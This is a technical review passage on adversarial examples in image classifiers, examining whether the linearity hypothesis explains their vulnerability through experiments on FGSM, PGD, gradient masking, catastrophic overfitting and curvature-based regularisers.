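The paper tests the role of flexibility by comparing support vector machines that have flat boundaries with ones that have increasingly flexible curved boundaries. The two tasks were telling 4s from 5s in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. All images were scaled to length 1. The "similarity-based" classifiers compare a new image with the training images, and the narrow version is the more flexible of the two.

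| Classifier | 4s and 5s: test error | Average change needed | Aeroplanes and cars: test error | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Similarity-based, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| Similarity-based, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, flexible classifiers were more accurate and two to four times as robust. On the photographs, they were more accurate but only slightly more robust, if at all. The theoretical limit for quadratic classifiers on the photographs was 0.87, so better training might have made those classifiers more robust.

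The paper reports a similar pattern for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all trained to an error rate of about 35%. Adding a second hidden layer made them clearly more robust, but adding a third made little difference.

### Attacks that leave the truth unchanged

A linear classifier's boundary can be close to an image without making the classifier vulnerable there, because the true boundary may be close too, and a small change may then really alter the class. Petersen and Zech prove a condition under which adversarial examples exist when the true classifier is also linear. Suppose an image is D from the true boundary and d from the model's, and the angle between the two weight vectors is φ. Crossing the model's boundary by the shortest route moves the image towards the true boundary by about d cos φ, so an adversarial example exists if D is greater than d|cos φ|.

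They illustrate it with data that lie on a single line, at right angles to the true boundary. A model whose boundary is at 81° to the true one still classifies all these data correctly, but every data point has an adversarial example. A point at distance 1 from the true boundary is only 0.16 from the model's, and crossing the model's boundary brings it just 0.02 closer to the true one.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) defines an attack as consistent if it changes the model's answer but leaves the true score unchanged. This is stricter than requiring the true label to stay the same, so counting consistent attacks gives a lower limit on a model's real vulnerability.

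When the truth is linear, a consistent change must be at right angles to the true weights. Only the part of the model's weights that is also at right angles to them can then help the attacker. If the model's weights are ŵ and this part is ŵ⊥, a consistent attack of length ε on an input x exists if and only if

ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ · x|.

This assumes that both boundaries pass through the origin. Since ‖ŵ⊥‖ is ‖ŵ‖ sin φ, the restriction makes the attacker go 1/sin φ times as far. At 30° that is twice as far, and at 90° the restriction adds no distance. If the model's weights point in exactly the right direction, no consistent attack exists, however many inputs there are.

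For normally distributed inputs that vary equally in all d directions and have a typical length of 1, the probability that a consistent attack exists is 2Φ(ε√d sin φ) − 1. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Number of inputs | Model 6° from the truth | Model 60° from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 61% |
| 784 | 23% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 70% | Almost 100% |

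Dimension matters because of how the data are distributed. When inputs vary equally in thousands of directions, their typical distance from any flat boundary through the origin is only about 1/√d. The black and white images don't vary this way, because thousands of pixels in each image always have the same value.

Vilucchio and colleagues also studied data that vary more in some directions than in others. They proved that if two classifiers' weights are at the same angle to the true weights, the classifier whose weights deviate in low-variance directions is more vulnerable than the one whose weights deviate in high-variance directions. This is the effect of boundary tilting, but their proof does not compare the classifier with the class averages.

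More training data brought the model closer to the truth and made consistent attacks less successful. But under the paper's assumptions, even the best possible estimate from limited data is slightly misaligned, so some vulnerability to consistent attacks would remain with any training method.

### Do extra features help?

They next studied a model with more features than it needs. A few hidden variables determine the true class, but the model receives only a larger set of noisy features derived from them. The attacker changes the hidden variables. Earlier work had shown that such a model behaves much like a two-layer network whose first layer is fixed at random values, which makes it a simple stand-in for an oversized network.

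The answer depended on how they counted errors:

- The **consistent robust error** is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong after the worst consistent attack, including those it got wrong anyway. Over the range they plotted, this fell as they added features.
- The **consistent boundary error** is the share that the model gets right at first and wrong after the attack. This stayed roughly constant or rose slightly.

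Extra features reduced ordinary mistakes, which lowered the first measure, but did not protect the inputs that the model got right. In the limit of extremely many features, both trends reverse. The model's score becomes unrelated to the correct answer, so ordinary mistakes increase again and fewer correct answers remain to attack. Whether overparameterised models are less robust therefore depends on the measure and the number of features.

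Vilucchio and colleagues tested the theory on two pairs of image classes: 0s and 1s from MNIST, and sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The boundary error rose with the number of features, while the robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data. The researchers replaced the real labels with those of a linear classifier fitted to a transformed version of the images, so these tests don't show that the true labeling rule is linear for real images.

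They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on the same artificial data in place of the linear model. As the number of features rose from 1,000 to 16,000, the boundary error again rose and the consistent robust error fell, so the two measures can move in opposite directions even when the model isn't linear.

### How much comes from linearity?

The tilt of the boundary and the gap between the class averages determine a linear classifier's average distance from the data in the 2-norm. The measurements in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

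| Average distance | 4s and 5s | Aeroplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the nearest training image of the other class | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Half the gap between the class averages | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Achieved by the linear support vector machine | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The drop from the first row to the second is the price of a flat boundary, which can't bend around individual images. It is a factor of about 2.6 for the digits and 3 for the photographs. The drop from the second row to the third comes from tilt, and is a factor of less than 2 in both cases. (It may be somewhat larger in reality, because the last row counts the distances of misclassified images as positive.)

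Linearity therefore contributes to these classifiers' fragility because a flat boundary is too inflexible for the task, rather than because small changes add up. Tilt is a separate problem that depends on the data, the regularisation and the scaling of the inputs. With weak regularisation, tilt can become the bigger problem, as the eightfold loss of distance on 3s and 7s shows.

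## Are deep networks close enough to linear for the argument to apply?

How close a deep network is to linear depends on how far the input moves. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) distinguishes three scales. At the microscopic scale, no ReLU switches between zero and active, so a ReLU network is exactly linear. At the macroscopic scale, the network is highly non-linear and has complicated boundaries. The linearity hypothesis concerns the mesoscopic scale in between, which is the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example.

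### Units that designers keep nearly linear

Goodfellow and colleagues expected networks to be too linear at this scale because designers choose units that behave linearly. Training relies on gradients, which pass easily through units with a steady slope.

- A ReLU has two straight parts, with a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones.
- A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. It is therefore linear until a different sum becomes the largest.
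- A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is curved. But near z = 0 it closely follows the straight line 0.5 + z/4. At z = 1 the sigmoid gives 0.73 and the line 0.75. At z = 4 the sigmoid gives 0.98 and its slope has dropped from 0.25 to 0.02, so it passes on almost no gradient. Designers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the middle region.

A network of nearly linear units isn't necessarily nearly linear itself. Each ReLU bends only once, but a network has thousands of them, and many could switch on or off along a short path. How much the network bends depends on how many units switch and how much each switch changes the slope.

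### What the success of FGSM shows

Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence was the success of FGSM, which produced an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a convolutional maxout network with ε = 0.1, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the rescaled pixel values. The error rate was 87.15%, and the network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Their ImageNet example was a single photograph, which GoogLeNet mislabelled after a change of 0.007.

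*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) describes this success as experimental confirmation of the linearity hypothesis. But an attack succeeds whenever it ends at a wrong answer, even if the loss doesn't change linearly along the step. The change in the loss equals the step multiplied by the average gradient along it, and FGSM uses the gradient at the image to estimate this average. A high error rate shows that the estimate was good enough to cause mistakes, but it doesn't show that the loss rose by the predicted amount.

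Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction and plotted all ten logits of a maxout network against ε. The curves were visibly piecewise linear, and the pieces looked long. Their length supports the hypothesis, but their straightness doesn't, because the logits of a maxout network are piecewise linear along any straight path. The plot covers only one image.

Another kind of plot shows which class a network predicts as an image moves in two directions at once. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces such plots for many CIFAR-10 images, with one direction following the gradient and the other chosen at random, at right angles to it. The boundaries between classes look roughly straight. This is weak evidence of linearity, because a random direction usually has little effect on the logits, so the boundary would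 run almost parallel to it even if the logits curved sharply along the gradient.

### Cutting the path into straight pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to check the whole path exactly. Their method divides the line between two inputs into pieces on which the network is linear. They illustrate it with a tiny network that assesses loan applicants from their age and their income in thousands of dollars. It has two outputs:

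ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3) and ReLU(2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3).

Suppose an applicant's age rises from 20 to 30 while their income rises steadily from 30 to 50.

1. Before the ReLUs, the two values are −1 and 4 at the start of the line, and 2 and −2 at the end.
2. Weighted sums change at a constant rate along a line. The first value therefore reaches zero one-third of the way along, and the second two-thirds of the way along.
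3. Cutting the line at these two points gives three pieces. No ReLU switches within a piece, so the network is linear there and its gradient is constant.
4. In a deeper network, the method repeats these steps for the next layer within each piece.

For networks with more than 60,000 units, this often takes only seconds, because most ReLUs never switch along the line.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to lines from test images to their misclassified FGSM versions. They reasoned that if the linearity hypothesis were right, each line should lie within a single piece. Instead, the lines crossed many. The researchers then compared the number of pieces per unit of distance with the number in a random direction. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, it was 213 in the FGSM direction, which changed the answer to "cat", and 129 in a random direction, which didn't change it. The ratio of these two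 densities for normally trained networks was:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 2.02 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that adversarial examples lie in unusually non-linear directions, and that this falsifies the linearity hypothesis's fundamental assumption. On MNIST, however, about a quarter of the lines in adversarial directions crossed no more linear pieces than lines in random directions did.

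They also conceded that the hypothesis requires only a reasonably constant gradient between the image and its adversarial version, which don't have to lie in the same linear piece. Goodfellow and colleagues can't have meant that the whole path is one piece, because their own plot already showed logits that bend.

Counting pieces also gives a slight bend the same weight as a sharp one. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that many of the bends matter little. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images and computed integrated gradients, which depend on the average gradient along the line. On three networks, the exact calculation needed an average of 2,583 to 14,065 gradients, one for each piece. An average of 92 to 223 evenly spaced gradients brought the error within 5%, excluding cases that needed more than 1,000. A linear function would need only one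 gradient, but these lines are also much longer than adversarial perturbations.

### A gradient error of 250%

Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore tested the weaker assumption too. They compared the gradient at each original image with the gradient on every piece of the line, giving longer pieces more weight. The error averaged more than 250% across all images. They took this as further evidence against the linearity hypothesis.

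Suppose the error is the length of the difference between two gradients, divided by the length of the first. If the gradient only changed direction, the error could never exceed 200%, which would require it to reverse completely. An error of 250% means that the gradient elsewhere on the line is at least 1.5 times as long as at the image. The networks must then have become steeper along the way. (If the error is instead an average over individual entries of the gradient, it is harder to interpret, because an entry that starts near zero can have an enormous relative error.)

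Part of the 250% could come from the softmax function rather than from the network's layers, because they describe the gradient they compared as the one that FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss. That gradient can grow even when the logits are linear in the input. In logistic regression, it equals the weights multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, apart from its sign. This probability rises from 0.7% at a margin of 5 to 50% at the boundary, which makes the gradient about 75 times as long.

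A one-step attack can still work when the logits' own gradient changes a lot. Suppose a model has two inputs and the gradient of its loss starts at (1, 1). FGSM raises both inputs by ε, which would raise the loss by 2ε if the gradient stayed constant. Now suppose the gradient switches to (3.5, −1.5) as soon as the attack begins. The change, (2.5, −2.5), is 2.5 times as long as the original gradient, so the error in the gradient is 250%. Yet the loss still rises by 3.5ε − 1.5ε = 2ε, because the change is perpendicular to the step.

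With thousands of inputs, the gradient can change in thousands of such directions without affecting the step. Changes along the step can also cancel out. If the slope is steeper than predicted on one piece and gentler on the next, the average may still be close to the prediction. The 250% figure shows that the gradient at the image poorly predicts the gradient elsewhere. To find out whether it also poorly predicts the damage, we would need to compare the predicted change in the logits with the actual change.

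### Comparing predictions with actual logits

Melamed and colleagues made this comparison for images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100. They moved images step by step towards adversarial examples and plotted the logits next to straight-line predictions made at the starting point. In the examples they show, the logits closely match the predictions, though the match was worse for an image that was hard to attack.

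They also measured how much the gradient changed, relative to its original length. The change was very small in random directions and larger in adversarial ones. The average change was about the same for ImageNet as for CIFAR-100, even though ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many inputs.

Melamed and colleagues' attack, MALT, uses this near-linearity to choose which classes to target. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT instead uses the distance formula for softmax regression. It takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, divides each one's logit gap by the length of the gradient difference, and attacks the nine with the smallest results. For one photograph, the attack succeeded with a class that ranked only 52nd by logit.

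MALT fooled the networks on every image that AutoAttack did, plus a few more, and ran about five times faster on ImageNet. But its success rate was at most 0.07 percentage points higher, and it was faster largely because it leaves out AutoAttack's slower components. MALT's ranking of target classes is better evidence that the gradient at the starting point gives useful information about which wrong classes are nearest. Successful attacks were more concentrated on the class MALT ranked first than on the wrong class with the highest logit.

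However, all of these networks had been trained for robustness in some way. That training may make a network more linear, so the results don't show how linear an ordinary network is.

### Linear near the object

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested three ordinary early ImageNet networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. They counted an answer as wrong only if the correct label was not among the network's top five predictions.

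Their first test checked for a very strong form of linearity. If a network were a single weighted sum of the pixels, adding a change to a photograph would shift the network's score by the score it gives the change alone. The shift and that score were unrelated. This rules out one linear function for all possible inputs, but the linearity hypothesis requires linearity only near real images.

The second test doubled the smallest change that fooled the network and drew a straight line between the correct class's scores on the original image and on the image with the doubled change. It then measured how far the actual score at the halfway point was from this line. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than in the first test. This error can be small even if the gradient fluctuates, as long as each half of the path changes the score by about the same amount. The test is therefore closer to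 what the hypothesis needs than counting linear pieces is, but it doesn't check the prediction that an attacker would make from the gradient at the original image.

Larger changes had less and less additional effect. Luo and colleagues attributed this to ReLUs, more of which output zero as the change grows.

The position of the change mattered too. Luo and colleagues computed a change for the whole photograph, then applied only the part inside a box around the object or only the part outside it. The inside part reduced accuracy almost as much as the whole change, while the outside part left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. L-BFGS concentrates its changes on the object, but they reported the same pattern for changes made from the sign of the gradient, which cover the photograph evenly.

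In a single linear classifier, changing the same pixels would do the most harm in every photograph, wherever the object was. Luo and colleagues therefore proposed that networks are locally linear in image regions containing an object they recognise, and may be non-linear elsewhere. The weights an attacker exploits would then depend on the picture.

### What happens after cropping

If the network is linear near the object, its score is the sum of one part from the photograph and another from the adversarial change. Luo and colleagues used this to predict the effect of foveation, which means cropping the picture to a region and resizing the result. Networks learn to recognise objects at many positions and sizes, so foveation should preserve the photograph's part of the score. It should weaken the adversarial part, because networks don't learn to respond in the same way to an adversarial pattern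 once it has been shifted or enlarged.

The experiment matched the prediction. These are top-five accuracies for the smallest L-BFGS changes:

| Network | Original photographs | After the attack | Attack, then crop to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 1.0% | 83.1% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 0.6% | 82.6% |

To fool the networks again after cropping, the L-BFGS changes had to be about five times as large.

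These recoveries are less impressive than they look, because the smallest successful change only just crosses the boundary and almost any disturbance could undo it. With fixed-size changes that people could hardly see, cropping raised accuracy by only 30 to 40 percentage points. Changes computed for the cropped picture also worked, although a different crop then restored most of the accuracy. The results fit local linearity, but they also fit a curved function whose weak directions depend on exactly how the picture is framed.

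### One step or many

FGSM is exact for a two-class linear model, so further steps add nothing. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024), a paper on adversarial training, applies the same reasoning to networks and argues that if the loss were linear enough, one-step and multi-step attacks would succeed about equally often. In practice, multi-step attacks usually do better. Salvatore and colleagues therefore hold that the linearity hypothesis does not easily explain the success of these attacks, and that local non-linearity must be a critical factor.

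*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) has the most detailed comparison of one-step and multi-step attacks on an undefended network. It uses Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step attack was FGSM, and the multi-step attack repeated small FGSM steps. Values of ε are on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Size of the change | Effect of FGSM | Comparison with the multi-step attack |
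|---|---|---|
| Smallest ε tested | Halves accuracy | Multi-step is stronger |
| Up to ε = 32 | Accuracy stays about the same | Multi-step is stronger |
| ε from 48 to 128 | Accuracy falls to almost zero | Multi-step no longer improves |

The flat stretch in the middle is stronger evidence against linear logits than the gap between the attacks. If the logits were linear, the loss along the FGSM direction would keep rising at least as fast as at the start, so we would expect more and more pictures to change class. Instead, about half of the pictures that the network had labelled correctly were still labelled correctly after a much larger step in the same direction. The later fall in accuracy is weak evidence either way, because changes that large make the pictures unrecognisable even to people.

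The gap isn't always so wide. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes FGSM as only slightly weaker than PGD against normally trained networks, and reports that either attack reduces accuracy to about zero. The largest gaps come from networks trained against FGSM, such as one in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that was 90.9% accurate under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. But that training can itself make the loss convoluted, so these gaps aren't evidence about ordinary networks.

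Which attack looks stronger can also depend on the norm. On the networks that Luo and colleagues tested, L-BFGS caused more errors than the one-step sign attack when they matched the average change per pixel, but fewer when they matched the largest change to any pixel. A fair test of linearity therefore has to give both attacks the same limit.

Even then, a multi-step attack can succeed where FGSM fails without any curvature in the logits. In the two-pixel softmax classifier from earlier, every logit is exactly linear, but the pixel changes that raise B's logit lower C's, and FGSM fails because it brightens both pixels. PGD usually starts from a random point within the allowed distance. If the limit is 0.25 and PGD starts at (0.6, 0.45) instead of (0.5, 0.5), class B is about twice as probable as C at the start, so following the gradient raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which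 increases B's logit. After enough steps the image reaches (0.75, 0.25), where the attack succeeds because B's logit is 1.75 and the correct class's is still 1.5.

ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, so this may explain some of the multi-step attack's advantage on Inception v3. Aiming both attacks at the gap between the correct class and the same wrong class would remove this effect. If the logits were linear, one step would then be the best possible attack, apart from the limits of the pixel range, so any remaining multi-step advantage would have to come from non-linearity.

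## Does making a network more or less linear change its robustness?

Measuring how linear ordinary networks are can't show whether linearity makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples, so researchers have made networks more or less linear and attacked them again. If the linearity hypothesis is right, less linear networks should be harder to fool.

These experiments are easy to misread, because making a network less linear can defeat gradient-based attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

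### Units that respond only near a centre

Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function (RBF) units. The simplest RBF unit outputs exp(−β‖x − μ‖²), where x is the input, μ is the unit's centre and β is a positive constant. The output is 1 at the centre and falls towards zero as x moves away in any direction, whereas a weighted sum keeps growing as x moves in the direction of the weight vector.

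One experiment on MNIST compared an RBF network without hidden layers to softmax regression, using FGSM adversarial examples (ε = 0.25) and the same kind of noise images as before.

| | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Error under FGSM | 99.9% | 55.4% |
| Average confidence in those errors | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| Noise images given a class with over 50% probability | 59.8% | 0% |

The largest of ten softmax probabilities is always at least 10%. The RBF network's confidence can be below 10% because its outputs don't have to add up to 1. On normal digits, its average confidence was 60.6%.

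Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, meaning they have low confidence when they are wrong. But the network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits. FGSM also isn't designed to produce confident errors. An attacker who wanted them would move images towards the centre of a wrong class.

RBF units generalise poorly because a digit that has moved or changed shape can be far from every centre. Adding layers might have helped, so Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model that was non-linear enough to resist attacks had a high error rate even on its training images. They saw a conflict between making a network easy to train and making it hard to fool.

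de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, blamed the training problem on the unit's flat tails. With β = 1, the slope is 0.86 at a distance of 0.7 from the centre, but only 0.0007 at a distance of 3. A unit that starts far from the data therefore gets almost no signal about which way to move.

De Alfaro designed a variant that outputs

exp(−max (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²),

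where the maximum is over the inputs i, w is the centre and each uᵢ sets how much input i matters. Only the input with the largest scaled difference counts, so many small changes can't add up. If every input can change by a small ε, the output changes by at most about 0.86ε times the largest uᵢ, however many inputs there are. (The paper's formula gives the square of this factor.) For a ReLU unit, the limit is ε‖w‖₁, which usually grows with the number of inputs.

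These networks reached only about 85% accuracy on MNIST when trained with ordinary gradient descent. De Alfaro replaced some of the true derivatives with artificial ones that don't vanish, which raised accuracy to 97.0%, compared with 98.6% for a ReLU network. Under attacks that reduced ReLU and sigmoid networks to less than 2% accuracy, these networks stayed above 90%. However, the flat tails and the maximum can mislead a gradient-based attack, so these results aren't conclusive evidence of robustness.

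*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) used RBF units only in the last layer. The network measures how far an image's features are from each class and rejects the image if even the nearest class is too far away. It resisted several attacks on MNIST. But rejecting an image is easier than classifying it correctly, and the layers that compute the features are still ordinary.

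### Networks that hide their gradients

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) started from the linearity hypothesis in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They added a penalty that pushed units into saturation, where the activation function is almost flat. Without adversarial training, their networks were 94% to 98% accurate on MNIST digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

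A month later, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) traced this kind of robustness to rounding errors. For example, a sigmoid unit with an input of 20 outputs 0.999999998, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to 1. If the computer then calculates the slope as output × (1 − output), it gets exactly zero. In a saturated sigmoid network that Brendel and Bethge trained, the entire gradient was zero for 97.9% of images, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

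They solved this by making the sigmoids less steep while calculating the gradient, then using the resulting perturbations against the original network. For instance, dividing the input of 20 by 10 gives a slope of about 0.01, which is enough because FGSM needs only the gradient's sign. They used a similar method for a ReLU network.

| Saturated network | Accuracy without an attack | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with the corrected gradient |
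|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they couldn't be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, built discontinuous networks by replacing ReLUs with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer's values are 3.00 and 2.99, the output is (3.00, 0). Raising the second value by 0.02 changes the output to (0, 3.01).

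Xiao and colleagues reported that their networks were more robust than ordinary ones, with or without adversarial training. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes the jumps as destroying the gradient information an attacker would use. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), researchers then showed that the defence was vulnerable, using PGD with 400 steps and averaging to better estimate the gradient. Strong non-linearity had again made adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them.

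### Training against a one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples. They minimised the average of the loss on each image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recalculated as the network changed. For a maxout network on MNIST, this cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence when it made an error was still 81.4%.

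One of their results suggests that FGSM was no longer finding the most harmful changes. Adversarial examples made for the original network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the newly trained one, slightly more than examples made with the new network's own gradient. An attacker who can use the network's own gradient should normally do better.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) later showed how large this problem can be on CIFAR-10. They trained networks against one-step attacks with ε = 8/255, then attacked them with 50 steps of PGD. Some training attacks started at the image and others at a random point within the allowed distance of it.

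| Attack used in training | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image, step of 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues called the failures catastrophic overfitting, because robustness to PGD suddenly drops to zero during training. When training avoids this collapse, the robustness can be real. For small MNIST networks, they used an exact solver to prove that the FGSM-trained network classifies 96.8% of digits correctly under every max-norm change of up to 0.1, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

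### How a network can resist one step but not several

A network can resist FGSM but still be vulnerable to an attack with smaller steps, as an invented example shows. Suppose an image's margin is 1 − 6t + 6t², where t is the fraction of the FGSM step that the image has moved. The slope at the start is −6, so a linear prediction gives a margin of −5 at the end of the step. The actual margin there is 1, so FGSM fails. But the margin is −0.5 halfway along, where an attack with smaller steps finds an image that the network misclassifies. Training that uses only the image at the end of the step doesn't penalise this curve.

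*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a similar loss of linearity during training. It was measured by gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the allowed distance ε of that image. The alignment is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, alignment fell within about one epoch (one pass through the training images).

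| | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The network had become far less linear, and it seemed twice as robust to FGSM. But PGD now fooled it every time.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of only four filters, or sets of weights, so it doesn't require depth. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Its output was mostly negative on normal images, so most of its ReLUs were off, but a little noise turned nearly half of them on and completely changed the gradient. Setting this filter's weights to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

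Their explanation also accounts for the effect of a random start. Wong and colleagues had suggested that training needs varied adversarial examples that cover the whole allowed region. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that PGD training worked just as well when they forced every pixel to change by exactly ε. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, so the linear approximation is more accurate. If the step is α, the typical change per pixel is

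√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With ε = 8/255, a step of 10/255 gives a typical change of about 7.1/255, while a step of 16/255 gives the full 8/255. This fits Wong and colleagues' results, in which the shorter step worked and the longer one failed. FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no random start was also about as effective as training with one.

A random start often only delays the collapse. In a CIFAR-10 comparison from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th. To prevent the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, equal to 1 minus the gradient alignment.

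| Training method | PGD accuracy, ε = 8/255 | PGD accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign depends only on the gradient's direction, so it rewards local linearity regardless of the gradient's size. It prevented the collapse by keeping FGSM accurate enough to train against. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that simply adding noise to the training images also prevents the collapse, and attributes this to better local linearity. The full mechanism is still uncertain, and *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) says that earlier methods, including GradAlign, don't adequately explain it.

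### Penalising curvature

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* reports that making a network more linear makes it more robust, the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity made networks fragile. The researchers first took a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it further on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced the curvature of its loss. At ε = 4/255, this also changed how much more effective a multi-step attack was than FGSM.

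| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 56.9% |

The more robust network was also the one on which a single step worked almost as well as twenty.

To test whether lower curvature could itself produce robustness, they trained networks without adversarial examples, using a penalty called CURE:

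‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, and h is a small distance. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same along the step. The penalty uses this direction because the loss tends to curve strongly along it.

With ε = 8/255, a normally trained network had 0.0% accuracy under PGD. Twenty more epochs of training with CURE raised this to 36.3%, and to 41.4% for a larger network. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%, respectively. On the larger network, 100 steps of PGD reduced CURE's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD, so CURE wasn't just hiding the gradient.

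The paper also derives how steepness and curvature combine. Suppose the loss must rise by c to change the answer, the gradient has length g, and the loss has curvature ν in its most curved direction. If the loss is quadratic and the gradient points in that direction, the nearest wrong answer is at a distance of

(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With c = 1, this gives:

| Length of the gradient | Distance with no curvature | Distance with curvature 4 |
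|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.68 |

When the loss is linear, making its gradient ten times smaller means an input must change ten times as much before the network misclassifies it. When the loss is strongly curved, the same reduction increases the required change by only about a third. A robust network therefore needs a loss with both a small gradient and low curvature.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

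Qin and colleagues penalised γ, the largest error in the linear prediction of the loss within the allowed distance. Their method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), minimises

loss(x) + λγ + μ|δ · gradient at x|,

where δ is the change for which the linear prediction is worst, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty discourages bending and the second discourages steepness.

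Qin and colleagues noticed that γ was about 10 in CIFAR-10 networks trained against one or two steps of PGD, and about 0.1 in networks trained against four or more. The first group had no robustness to a strong attack, while the second was about 46% accurate. When they then penalised only γ, using two steps to find the worst δ, accuracy under a strong attack was 44.5%, compared with 0% for adversarial training with two steps.

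The full method did better than adversarial training in most of their comparisons.

| Images and perturbation size | Adversarial training | LLR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 6.3% | 6.1% |

Training on ImageNet at 4/255 took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training. At 16/255, however, accuracy on unaltered photographs was 51.2% with LLR and 64.1% with adversarial training.

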